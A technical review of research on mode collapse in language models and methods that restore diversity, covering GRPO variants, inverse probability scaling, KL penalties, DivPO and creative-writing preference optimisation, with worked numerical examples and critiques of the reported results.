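Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that models can describe variation far better than they can produce it one answer at a time. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 separate requests. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

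Across five such tasks, the model put an average of 52% of the probability on the wrong answers when given ordinary requests. Rewording the request or asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced this only to 43% at best. Asking for the probabilities or for a list of example answers reduced it to 3%. However, the model could describe these targets by repeating what the prompt had told it.

Raising the temperature would not have solved the problem. For some targets, the log-probabilities of the top two answers differed by more than 14. A 70/30 split between them would have required a temperature of about 17, but the software allowed a maximum of 2.

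Opinion surveys are a stronger test because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people. The combined answers put 46% of the probability on the wrong options. Asking once for the distribution of opinions reduced this to 22%, which is still a large error, and performed about as well as Verbalized Sampling. A model can therefore contain useful information about variation that its separate answers don't show.

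Jang and colleagues also compared base models with their tuned versions. The average share of probability on wrong answers rose from 19% to 34% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 20% to 45% for Mistral-7B and from 20% to 54% for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral's training, according to its public description, included supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback, so biased ratings are unlikely to explain its result. In OLMo-2, the share rose at every stage, from 24% in the base model to 32% after supervised fine-tuning, 41% after preference tuning and 44% after reinforcement learning.

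These results are compatible with typicality bias being one of several causes of mode collapse, but they are hard to reconcile with biased ratings being necessary for it. They also show that base models aren't reliable samplers, since all three failed on both tasks that combined five options with unequal probabilities.

### Similar answers from different models

Asking several models the same question is another way to seek variety, but it works less well if their answers overlap. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Artificial Hivemind*, which won a best paper award at the NeurIPS conference (Allen School, 2026). They chose 100 of 26,000 open-ended requests by real chatbot users and collected 50 answers to each from every model. Their main results cover 25 models.

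For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a collection of phone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' output as possible causes, but didn't test either.

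These similarities look less extreme when compared with the baseline from Schaeffer and colleagues, in which different ideas for the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Some of the averages between models are barely higher. There is also no human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

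Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that simply mixing models adds little diversity. Taking 25 answers from each of the two best models, instead of 50 from the best one, changed diversity coverage from 23.8% to 25.6% on one set of prompts and from 47.0% to 45.6% on another. Choosing the best of 18 models for each prompt would have raised coverage to 33.0% and 59.6%, but that requires knowing in advance which model will do best. A trained selector reached only 26.3% on the first set.

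Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, which sets its cutoff for unlikely tokens according to the model's confidence. Even at a temperature of 2, 61% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that changes to training should be part of the solution. Schaeffer and colleagues object that human evaluations had not shown that min-p increases diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods that leave the model unchanged.

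They tested a simpler method, rewording the prompt, by asking 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics. When they told a model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, the number of independent directions in which its answers' embeddings varied rose from 17 to 29. Among answers that a judge model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, so part of the greater variety may be in wording rather than ideas. The experiment did not measure quality.

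### Reward models where raters disagree

Preference tuning depends on how a reward model scores answers that people like equally or disagree about. Most preference datasets contain only a few ratings per answer, too few to study these cases well. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 independent choices for each of 500 pairs. People often disagreed about which of two answers was better.

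Jiang and colleagues then compared average human ratings with scores from language models, model judges and six leading reward models. The correlations were much lower for answers of similar quality and for answers that divided the raters.

We would expect part of this drop from the statistics alone. When answers differ little in quality, random variation in the ratings hides more of the real differences, so even a good reward model would show a lower correlation. The average rating is also less precise when raters disagree. The results therefore don't show that reward models make larger errors on these answers, or that the errors favour familiar text.

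Errors of an ordinary size can nevertheless do more damage here, because there is no real difference in quality to outweigh them.

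## Reinforcement learning that gives rare correct answers more weight

When a program checks the answers, human raters' taste for familiar text no longer affects the reward, and every correct answer gets the same reward. The model's output still often becomes less varied. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes how models often get better at solving problems in one attempt but worse at solving them at least once in many attempts. We would expect this if training made common correct answers more common and rare ones rarer. Several research groups have therefore tried to give rare correct answers more weight.

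### How GRPO works

Most of these groups start from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, call the de facto standard algorithm for improving reasoning in language models. A training step has four parts:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often between 8 and 32.
2. A checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0.
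3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one.

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are correct, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73. If all or none are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

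Two limits keep the model from changing too fast. Once an answer's probability has risen by a set fraction in one update, often 20%, that answer stops contributing to that update. Many versions also include a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model.

An answer's advantage doesn't depend on how probable the answer was. But a common answer appears in the group more often than a rare one, so it receives more updates in total.

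### Does maximising expected reward cause collapse?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these extra pushes make collapse inevitable. They analyse a simplified model in which each possible answer i has its own score, and a higher score means a higher probability p_i. Training adjusts the scores to increase the expected reward, Σ p_i r_i. The push on each score is then

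p_i · a_i,

where a_i is the answer's reward minus the average reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the difference between their pushes:

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

As a remedy, they divide each reward by the answer's current probability, which they call inverse probability scaling (IPS). The push becomes r_i − p_i R, where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible answers. Here are both rules for three answers, two of them correct:

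| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Push, ordinary rule | Push, with IPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.16 | −0.40 |

Under the ordinary rule, the log-ratio of A to B grows at a rate of 0.04, although both answers are correct. With IPS, it falls at a rate of 0.4, and A and B become more equal.

The lead of common answers does grow in this model, but the claim of inevitable exponential collapse is too strong. Exponential growth would require the gap between the pushes to stay at least constant. In this example, the advantage of A and B equals the probability of C, so it shrinks as the model learns to avoid C. Solving the equations from the same starting point gives:

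| Probability of C | Probability of A | Probability of B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 1.7 |
| 2% | 74% | 25% | 3.0 |
| 1% | 78% | 21% | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 9.5 |

The ratio eventually grows only as the square root of training time. In large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds up all three pushes by the same factor, so it shortens training time but doesn't change the table.

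Sinha and colleagues also write that the argument holds when rewards are equal. That is true of two correct answers when there are also wrong ones, but if every answer has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the proportions don't drift.

Any mixture of A and B earns an expected reward of 1, so the objective does not favour either. The drift comes from how gradient steps on the scores approach that maximum. A rule that multiplied both probabilities by the same factor would keep them at 5 to 3. The ideal result of training with a KL penalty would also keep that ratio, so the penalty can do more than delay collapse. Chance can also narrow the output, because a small group may contain several copies of A and no B.

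In practice, reinforcement learning does not always reduce variety much. The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 lost little variety, although most of them barely improved on the base model.

An earlier forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also attributed mode collapse to the update rule and proposed an alternative that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement.

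### Dividing rewards by frequency

An answer's exact probability is unknown in practice, so IPS-GRPO estimates it from the answer's share of the group. Suppose a group of 16 contains ten copies of A, four of B and two of C. Each copy of A then gets a reward of 1.6 and each copy of B gets 4, so the rewards for A and for B each total 16. A lower limit on the estimated share, such as 0.2, keeps a single rare answer from dominating the update.

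On average, the division cancels the effect of frequency, so the update is the same as cross-entropy training on a dataset in which every correct answer appears equally often. IPS therefore spreads probability more evenly across correct answers than the starting model does, and is not designed to match the frequencies in the training data. *MaD-RL* (2026) derives nearly the same reward from forward KL divergence. Its reward is the target probability divided by the model's probability, minus 1.

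This can lower quality when answers earn partial rewards, because training aims to give each answer a probability proportional to its reward. If one answer earns 1 and a hundred mediocre answers earn 0.1 each, the best answer gets only about 9% of the probability. Ordinary reward maximisation would favour the best answer.

Sinha and colleagues tested IPS-GRPO on three kinds of task. In the grid task, a program moves through a grid and earns a reward that depends on where it stops, and several stopping places are equally good. HypoSpace is a set of puzzles with several valid answers, such as finding every causal graph that fits some observations. They trained Gemma-3 4B Instruct, a small language model from Google, on these puzzles. In the molecule task, a chemical model proposes molecules that should bind to a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, resemble known drugs and be possible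 to make. They compared IPS-GRPO with GRPO on the first two tasks and with REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method, on the molecule task.

| Task | Measure of diversity | Baseline | IPS-GRPO | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional grid | Distance from ideal distribution (lower is better) | 0.028 | 0.003 | Included in the ideal distribution |
| Causal graphs | Valid answers found | 16.0% | 43.9% | No separate figure |
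| 3D structures | Valid answers found | 31.6% | 90.0% | No separate figure |
| Boolean formulas | Valid answers found | 9.5% | 60.7% | No separate figure |
| Molecules | Different molecules found | 5,695 | 7,371 | Score above 0.80 |
| Molecules | Different molecules found | 418 | 1,580 | Score above 0.85 |

The molecule results are the best evidence that variety increased without a loss of quality, because they count only molecules above a fixed score. Each method had the same budget of 10,000 evaluations. On a harder version of the task, which allowed only certain chemical reactions, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 molecules above 0.80 and REINVENT found one. However, software calculated the scores, and nobody made or tested the molecules.

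The HypoSpace improvements are large, but a model could find more valid answers while producing more invalid ones. Without the share of valid answers, we can't tell whether accuracy on a single attempt rose or fell. The result for causal graphs also depends on the settings. With a lower limit of 0.2, IPS-GRPO found 17.6% of the answers with groups of 4, 43.9% with groups of 16 and 25.6% with groups of 32. The 43.9% in the table is the best result from the 15 combinations that Sinha and colleagues tried.

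IPS-GRPO also protects only the kinds of variety that the developer counts. In another grid experiment, two goals had the same reward, but 35 paths led to the first and 7 to the second. After training, GRPO reached the first goal almost every time, while IPS-GRPO reached both about equally often but used only a few paths to each. The same limitation applies to maths problems with one correct number. If the developer counts only the final number, IPS-GRPO multiplies the rewards of all correct solutions by the same factor, which GRPO's normalisation then cancels.

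### Reward differences and the KL penalty

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study the ideal result of training rather than the process of reaching it. With the usual reverse KL penalty of strength β, this result has the same form as in preference tuning, so a weak penalty turns tiny differences in reward into large differences in probability. With β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.005 multiplies an answer's probability relative to another's by about 150. When answers have equal rewards, their starting proportions stay the same whatever the value of β, so training neither restores variety among them nor reduces it further.

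Forward KL is usually called mode-covering, so it might seem to solve the problem. But GX-Chen and colleagues point out that adding a forward KL penalty to a reward is different from minimising forward KL to a varied target. Setting the derivative of the penalised objective to zero gives

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where π* is the ideal result, π_ref is the starting model, R(y) is the reward for answer y, and Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Equal rewards again preserve the starting proportions. Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start and earn rewards of 1 and 0.9. With β = 0.001, the second answer ends up with a probability of about 0.5%. Under reverse KL it would practically disappear, so forward KL preserves more, but the result is still very uneven.

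*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another problem, which arises when a model can't represent the ideal distribution. Suppose one reachable model answers correctly 98% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1 from the starting model, while a narrower one is correct 99% of the time and has a divergence of 10. If the total score is accuracy minus β times the divergence, the first model scores higher at β = 0.1 (0.88 against −0.01), but the narrower one scores higher at β = 0.001 (0.980 against 0.979). A very weak penalty can therefore make a tiny gain in accuracy outweigh a large loss of variety.

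GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of good answers so that they all have the same probability in the ideal result. It takes a good answer z that the starting model already finds likely and gives every equally good answer y a bonus of

β log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)].

If A and B are equally good and start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, B's bonus with β = 0.1 is only 0.051. Quality and diversity reportedly both improve for language models and chemical models, with either forward or reverse KL.

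"Rare" here means improbable under the starting model, so an answer can be rare without using an unusual idea. Making a proof longer or wording it oddly usually lowers its total probability, so either change could earn a bonus without adding a new idea. *SAGE* reports that improbable tokens mostly mark unusual numbers or phrasing, not a different line of reasoning.

### The unlikeliness reward

He et al. studied proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which could already write some of these proofs, on 9,600 theorems. The trained model had a higher success rate than the starting model when given up to about 16 attempts, but a lower one with more attempts. GRPO rarely raised the probability of the least likely correct proofs.

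The chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds depends heavily on rare correct proofs. Suppose a model solves one problem in half of its attempts and another in one of every 512 on average, and training raises both probabilities by a fifth. For the first problem, the chance of success in a single attempt rises from 50% to 60%, but at least one success in 512 attempts was already almost certain. For the second, the chance of success in a single attempt barely changes, but the chance of at least one success in 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%.

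The unlikeliness reward of He et al. ranks the proofs in each group by the probability the model assigns them. If the most probable proof is correct, it gets a reward of 0.75 instead of 1. The reward for a correct proof rises with its rank, to about 0.99 for the least probable proof in a group of 32. Wrong proofs still get 0. Training skips groups in which every proof is correct, so the method doesn't make proofs more varied for problems the model always solves.

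The best version also made two passes over each batch and used a KL penalty five times as strong. Strengthening the penalty alone prevented the decline at large numbers of attempts but improved little on the starting model. Extra passes helped even without the unlikeliness reward. He and colleagues explain that the first pass pushes likely proofs to GRPO's limit on how much their probabilities can change, so later passes act mainly on unlikely proofs.

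In a larger run, the model solved 88.8% of 200 unseen theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% before training and 87.5% for DeepSeek's own reinforcement-trained version. On miniF2F, a harder standard test, it solved 50.6%, slightly less than the DeepSeek version's 51.2%. The method therefore seems useful, but on new kinds of problem it is not clearly better than existing training.

He and colleagues suspect that the optimiser, rather than GRPO's objective, causes the bias towards likely proofs. In a simplified model by Sinha and colleagues, gradient steps can favour a common answer even when the objective doesn't, which may explain the bias.

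### Matching a distribution of rewards

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to match a target distribution instead of maximising reward. The target multiplies the starting model's probability for an answer by exp(15r), where r is the reward after normalisation within the group. Training minimises the squared difference between the model's log-probability for an answer and the target's, averaging log-probabilities over tokens so that long answers don't dominate.

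Apart from the normalisation and averaging, this target is what a reverse KL penalty with β = 1/15 would ideally produce. FlowRL therefore gives rare answers no explicit bonus, and equally rewarded answers of the same length should keep their starting proportions. It may still preserve more variety than GRPO by keeping the model closer to the target.

Zhu and colleagues report that FlowRL is more accurate than GRPO in maths and programming. Its maths solutions also scored nearly twice as high for diversity as those of the best baseline, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Other groups have not reproduced the advantage. On HypoSpace, Sinha and colleagues found fewer valid answers with FlowRL than with GRPO in two of the three tasks. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average maths accuracy of 40.2% for FlowRL and 42.5% for GRPO. Both groups were comparing FlowRL with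 their own methods and may have tuned it less carefully.

Li and colleagues' method, DMPO, adds a distribution-matching term to GRPO. For each group of sampled answers, it sets a target share for every answer, proportional to exp(r/α), and compares this with the share the model gives that answer. An answer counts as rare if the model gives it less than its target share. The method can act only on answers that appear in the group.

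The targets still give wrong answers some probability. For example, if half of the answers are correct, with rewards of 1 and 0 and α = 1, wrong answers get 27% of the target probability. The GRPO term has to counteract this. On a set of visual optimisation problems, the matching term alone performed almost the same as GRPO, and combining the two worked better.

On the text version of these problems, DMPO raised the share of valid solutions from 83.4% to 85.3%. Average quality, measured relative to a specialised solver with invalid solutions counted as zero, rose from 40.1% to 43.9%. Li and colleagues interpret the better solutions as a sign of wider exploration, but they don't show that the trained model's answers vary more, and they report that its entropy was lower than with GRPO.

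### Uncertain steps and neglected strategies

*SAGE* leaves the reward unchanged and alters the starting distribution in the KL penalty. Its most successful version gives extra weight to tokens where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain, which often includes the choice of an approach. With SAGE, 3.3% of correct solutions to competition problems showed signs of proof by contradiction, compared with 0.8% with GRPO. These figures are approximate because a keyword search identified the proofs.

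Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, look for variety in strategies, which they define as groups of answers that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. In their tests, these groups roughly matched methods that people would recognise as different.

In many of their GRPO runs, accuracy rose for a while and then abruptly collapsed, even with a KL penalty. They attribute the collapse to a loss of strategies and support this with two theorems. The first is that training concentrates on a single strategy under certain conditions on the learning rate and answer length. The second is that good accuracy on varied problems requires several strategies. The second theorem's conditions don't hold on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, so accuracy need not collapse there when the model loses strategies.

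In their remedy, Mesh Learning, a stronger model suggests four strategies for each training problem. A penalty then favours the strategies whose correct answers have gained least in probability since training began. This protects neglected strategies but doesn't aim to make all strategies equally common. If every strategy's probability grew by the same factor, the strategies would keep their starting proportions.

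The table compares these methods with GRPO. The accuracy figures for different methods come from different models and tests, so they aren't comparable with one another.

| Method | What counts as rare | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikeliness reward | A proof with a low rank in its group | Slightly worse | Training theorems solved in 32 attempts: 81.9% to 84.0% |
| FlowRL, 32-billion-parameter model | No explicit definition | Maths: 38.3% to 48.4% | No maths figure |
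| FlowRL, 7-billion-parameter model | No explicit definition | Programming: 32.8% to 37.4% | Programming, 16 attempts: 52.3% to 56.3% |
| DMPO | An answer below its target share in the group | Maths: 42.5% to 44.5% | None in the main results |
| SAGE | A continuation at an uncertain point | Maths: 26.6% to 28.4% | Maths, 256 attempts: 71.4% to 72.9% |
| Mesh Learning, Qwen3-4B | A strategy that has gained little | AIME 2026: 43.3% to 56.7% | AIME 2026, 128 attempts: up to 32.6 points better than other methods |

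Mesh Learning has the largest gains, but AIME, a school mathematics competition, has only 30 problems a year. With four attempts at each problem, the single-attempt gain is 16 more correct answers out of 120. The stronger model's suggestions may also have contributed. GRPO with the same suggestions showed no gain on this test, so the suggestions aren't sufficient by themselves, but the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would work without them.

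SAGE's gains are small compared with the variation between repeated runs, but its experiments usefully compare penalties. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO lowered success within 256 attempts from 71.4% to 70.1%, while switching to forward KL raised it to 72.7% and left single-attempt accuracy almost unchanged. The direction of KL may matter somewhat in practice, even if neither direction guarantees varied output.

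### Why the check must be reliable

A bonus for rare correct answers also rewards rare mistakes that the checker accepts. Suppose a problem has one correct answer and 100 different wrong ones, and the checker always accepts the correct answer but accepts each wrong one 5% of the time. Ordinary reward maximisation favours the correct answer, because its average reward is 1 and each wrong answer's is 0.05. IPS ideally gives each answer a probability proportional to its average reward. The wrong answers' average rewards add up to 5, so the correct answer gets one-sixth of the probability.

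Having no correctness check at all would be worse. If every answer earned a reward of 1, IPS would aim to make all possible answers equally likely, and most possible strings of text are nonsense. The unlikeliness reward would similarly favour the proofs the model was least likely to produce, whether or not they were valid.

Some researchers replace the checker with a majority vote among the model's own answers. A rare correct answer then counts as wrong, and a bonus for rarity can't correct this because the answer's reward is already zero. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) warns that such voting can make a model settle on one answer everywhere, and proposes updating the model on its reasoning but not on its final answer.

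Lean is unusually suitable for these methods because it checks the whole proof. Checking only the final number may let through a strange, invalid solution that reaches the right result by chance, and a program may pass its tests but fail on other inputs. In both cases, the extra reward for rarity could make the mistake more common. Stories and jokes have no comparable test of correctness, so rewarding their variety relies on a less certain judgement of quality.

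## Rewarding diversity and quality together in creative writing

To train a model to write stories that are both good and varied, developers need a judge of quality and a measure of how much the stories differ. Several research groups have built both into training, because simpler methods leave models' stories much more alike than people's.

### How alike the stories and poems are

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared ten models with human writers. They collected two popular human stories for each of 44 prompts from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and had every model write two stories per prompt. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all leading models in early 2026.

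Judges saw a reference story and two others written for the same prompt, and decided which of the two had a narrative closer to the reference. People judged 100 such sets, twice each. When the reference came from one model, they picked another model's story over a human one 91% of the time. When the reference was by a person, they still picked a model's story over another person's 73% of the time, although this comparison was based on only 11 sets.

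D K and Hatzel then automated the comparison. GPT-5 extracted each story's themes, actions and outcomes, and embeddings of these determined which candidate was closer to the reference story. This method agreed with people 82% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with one another (86%). For most models outside the small OLMo family, a second story by the same model was closer in 80% to 90% of comparisons. When the reference was human, the second human story was closer in only 31%.

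A figure below 50% means that human stories are typically closer to a model's story than to each other. We would expect this if models wrote something close to the average human story. If stories were points scattered around a centre, the average squared distance between two stories would be twice the average squared distance from a story to the centre. Models may also follow the prompt more closely than people do.

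D K and Hatzel tested two common remedies, which did little. They showed each model all the earlier model-written stories for a prompt and asked for one as different as possible. Each model repeated itself less, but the models' stories remained much closer to one another than to human stories. They also raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 for three versions of a small OLMo model. Only the version without preference tuning changed much, with its second story winning 77% of comparisons instead of 99%. They did not test temperatures above 1.

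Poems by language models are also repetitive. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write more than 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 topics. For each pair of poems, they divided the number of content words the two shared by the number of distinct content words across both. Two haiku with ten distinct content words each would score 3/17, or 0.18, if they shared three. Haiku were the most alike, averaging 0.159, and couplets the least, averaging 0.082. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models began 17% of theirs with "in twilight's hush".

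The models can produce many more words than they normally use. Even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words, but the most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes. In a collection of 1,442 mostly canonical human poems, the figure was 12%. Sample size may explain part of this gap, because a larger collection contains more one-off rhymes, so its top 1% includes more pairs.

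Matthews and Hamilton conclude that models approach human diversity when prompts are especially rare or unusual, and they advise users to ask for something specific. However, they report no test comparing rare prompts with common ones. The ranking of forms does not provide this comparison, since couplets are not rare. They also did not judge whether the poems were good.

Whether post-training reduces variety depends partly on whether bad stories are counted. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) uses a measure called effective semantic diversity, which counts differences only among outputs of acceptable quality. By this measure, post-trained models produced more varied creative writing than base models, with a language model as the judge. This is consistent with the human comparison, because a model can write more usable stories than its base model and still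 vary much less than people do.

### Choosing which answers to compare

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) change how the examples for preference tuning are chosen. Their ordinary DPO baseline trains the model on the best and worst of several answers. Their method, DivPO, instead uses a rare answer from the good ones as the preferred example and a common answer from the bad ones as the rejected example.

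A reward model first scores every answer. A setting called ρ then determines which answers count as good or bad. With ρ = 30%, the good answers are those within 30% of the score range from the top, and the bad ones are those within 30% of the range from the bottom. Here are five invented answers to a request for a story about a storm:

| Answer | Quality score | Average log-probability per token |
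|---|---|---|
| A. A lighthouse keeper guides a ship home | 9.0 | −0.8 |
| B. A town auctions the furniture it finds in its trees | 7.5 | −1.4 |
| C. A sailor writes a last letter | 5.5 | −1.1 |
| D. A lighthouse keeper's tale breaks off halfway | 4.0 | −0.9 |
| E. Unconnected sentences about the weather | 2.0 | −2.5 |

The scores span 7 points, and 30% of that is 2.1, so answers A and B count as good (at least 6.9) and D and E as bad (at most 4.1). DivPO chooses B, the less probable good answer, and rejects D, the more probable bad one. Ordinary DPO would choose A and reject E. With ρ = 10%, only A and E would qualify, so both methods would use the same pair.

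DivPO then uses the standard DPO loss,

L = −log σ(z), with z = β log[π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)].

Here y_c is the preferred answer, y_r is the rejected one, π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. In the example, nothing directly discourages E, the incoherent answer. In one task, Lanchantin and colleagues added pairs of valid and invalid answers to keep quality from falling.

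"Diverse Preference Optimization" compares two methods of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DivPO and DPO. In one task, the model listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The table shows how many different words appeared across 16 lists, out of a possible 80. The reward model ArmoRM scored quality.

| Model | Different words | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
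| Starting model | 47.8 | |
| DPO | 31.1 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 39.7% |

With ρ = 10%, DivPO was slightly better than DPO on both measures. Larger gains in variety came with a loss of quality, and at ρ = 50% the lists were worse than the starting model's.

The paper's abstract reports a 74.6% increase in "story diversity". This matches the difference between DPO and DivPO with ρ = 30% in this table, so it applies to lists of five words rather than full stories. To get full stories, Lanchantin and colleagues gave the lists to the original Llama model, which wrote a paragraph from each. The stories from DivPO's lists contained 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's lists, and their average ArmoRM score was slightly lower, at 0.160 compared with 0.164.

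Stories with more varied words were not necessarily more varied in content. Lanchantin and colleagues print four of the DivPO stories for the title "The City of Lost Sounds". All four describe a city full of whispers, echoes or forgotten melodies, and two feature a murmuration of starlings.

Another task asked for random people with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. On average, 54% of these details were unique with the best version of DivPO, compared with 24% for the starting model and 9% for the corresponding version of DPO. The ArmoRM score barely changed. This version of DivPO produced about 5,200 different first names for 10,000 people. Names repeated less often than they would in a real population, which is consistent with DivPO's stated goal of making all good answers about equally likely.

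### Giving unusual answers more weight

A related approach keeps the usual pairs but gives more weight to those in which the preferred answer is unusual. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, multiply the loss for each pair by the preferred answer's deviation, δ, which measures how much it differs from the other answers to the same prompt:

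L = −δ log σ(z).

If B has a deviation of 0.6 and A has 0.2, a pair in which B beats D counts three times as much as one in which A beats D. A pair in which A beats B still lowers B's probability relative to A's, but it gets the smaller weight.

The weights can also change which answer the model learns to prefer. If raters choose A and B equally often but B's wins have three times the weight, the loss is lowest when σ(z) gives B a 75% chance of winning, as if raters had preferred B three times out of four. In general, the weighting has the same effect as adding log δ to the reward when the data contain disagreements. If everyone prefers A, the weight affects only how strongly the model learns from that pair.

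Chung and colleagues applied the same idea to DPO and the related odds ratio preference optimisation. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports that diversity rose by 23% and quality fell by 5%. The quality score came from a reward based on Reddit data, and human testers supported the findings. Given a prompt about a trembling new king, GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous rulers, while a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the new method also wrote about bear princes and an underwater world.

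Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extend the weight to four qualities:

L = −(λ_d δ + λ_n ν + λ_s ξ + λ_q γ) log σ(z).

The terms δ, ν, ξ and γ are the diversity, novelty, surprise and quality of the preferred answer, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. The λ values set the weight of each term. Setting λ_d to 1 and the others to 0 gives the loss of Chung and colleagues.

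- Diversity is the answer's average embedding distance from the other preferred answers to the same prompt.
- Novelty starts from the average distance in meaning between the words within an answer. The score is the absolute difference between this figure and the figure for the other answers.
- Surprise is the answer's perplexity under another language model, Gemma-2-27B.
- Quality is the score from a reward model.

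Some of these measures can reward bad writing. Novelty is an absolute difference from the average, so an answer whose words are unusually similar to one another scores as highly as one whose words are unusually different by the same amount. Random letters would score very high on surprise. As a safeguard, the weight applies only to answers that people have already preferred.

The preferences came from ratings of human answers to more than 30 kinds of creativity test, such as finding new uses for a rope. Ismayilzada and colleagues kept only answers on which the raters fully agreed, leaving 42,058 pairs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct and compared them with models trained by ordinary DPO or supervised fine-tuning, and with commercial models such as GPT-4o.

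The model trained for each trait scored highest on it, without a large loss in overall quality. A reward model trained on the same collection of human preferences judged overall quality, and the other scores used the same formulas as the training weights. The scores therefore show that training increased the traits it rewarded, but they are weaker evidence that readers would notice the difference. Including the quality term in the weight improved quality but reduced novelty, diversity or surprise.

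In a separate test, 15 people compared pairs of sentence endings and chose the more creative one. The version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four comparison models, including GPT-4o. The 320 comparisons were spread over 20 pairings of models, so each pairing had only 16, and a win rate of 75% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. For each prompt, the researchers used only each model's four answers with the highest automatic creativity scores, so the results don't describe the models' typical output.

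The creative models were also more likely to produce unsafe or toxic text, even when not prompted to. This may be partly because the training data include answers to tests of malevolent creativity.

### Multiplying quality by difference in meaning

DARLING, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, uses reinforcement learning instead of fixed pairs. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a trained classifier decides for each pair whether the two mean essentially the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it. The reward is

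r_DARLING = r × Norm(diversity),

where r is a quality score from a reward model and Norm keeps the diversity between 0 and 1.

Li and colleagues illustrate the measure with four jokes about programming, two of which use the same pun on "bug". Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three, so its diversity is 2/3, while the other jokes have a diversity of 1. Suppose the "bug" jokes have a quality of 0.9 and the others 0.7. If Norm leaves the diversity scores unchanged, multiplying them by quality gives rewards of 0.6 for the "bug" jokes and 0.7 for the others. DARLING would therefore favour the other two jokes over the "bug" jokes, which training on quality alone would favour.

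Multiplying quality by diversity means that an answer with zero quality gets a reward of zero, however unusual it is. But this works properly only with positive quality scores. If two bad answers both had a quality of −1, the one with a diversity of 0.5 would get −0.5 and the one with a diversity of 1 would get −1, so training would favour the more common bad answer.

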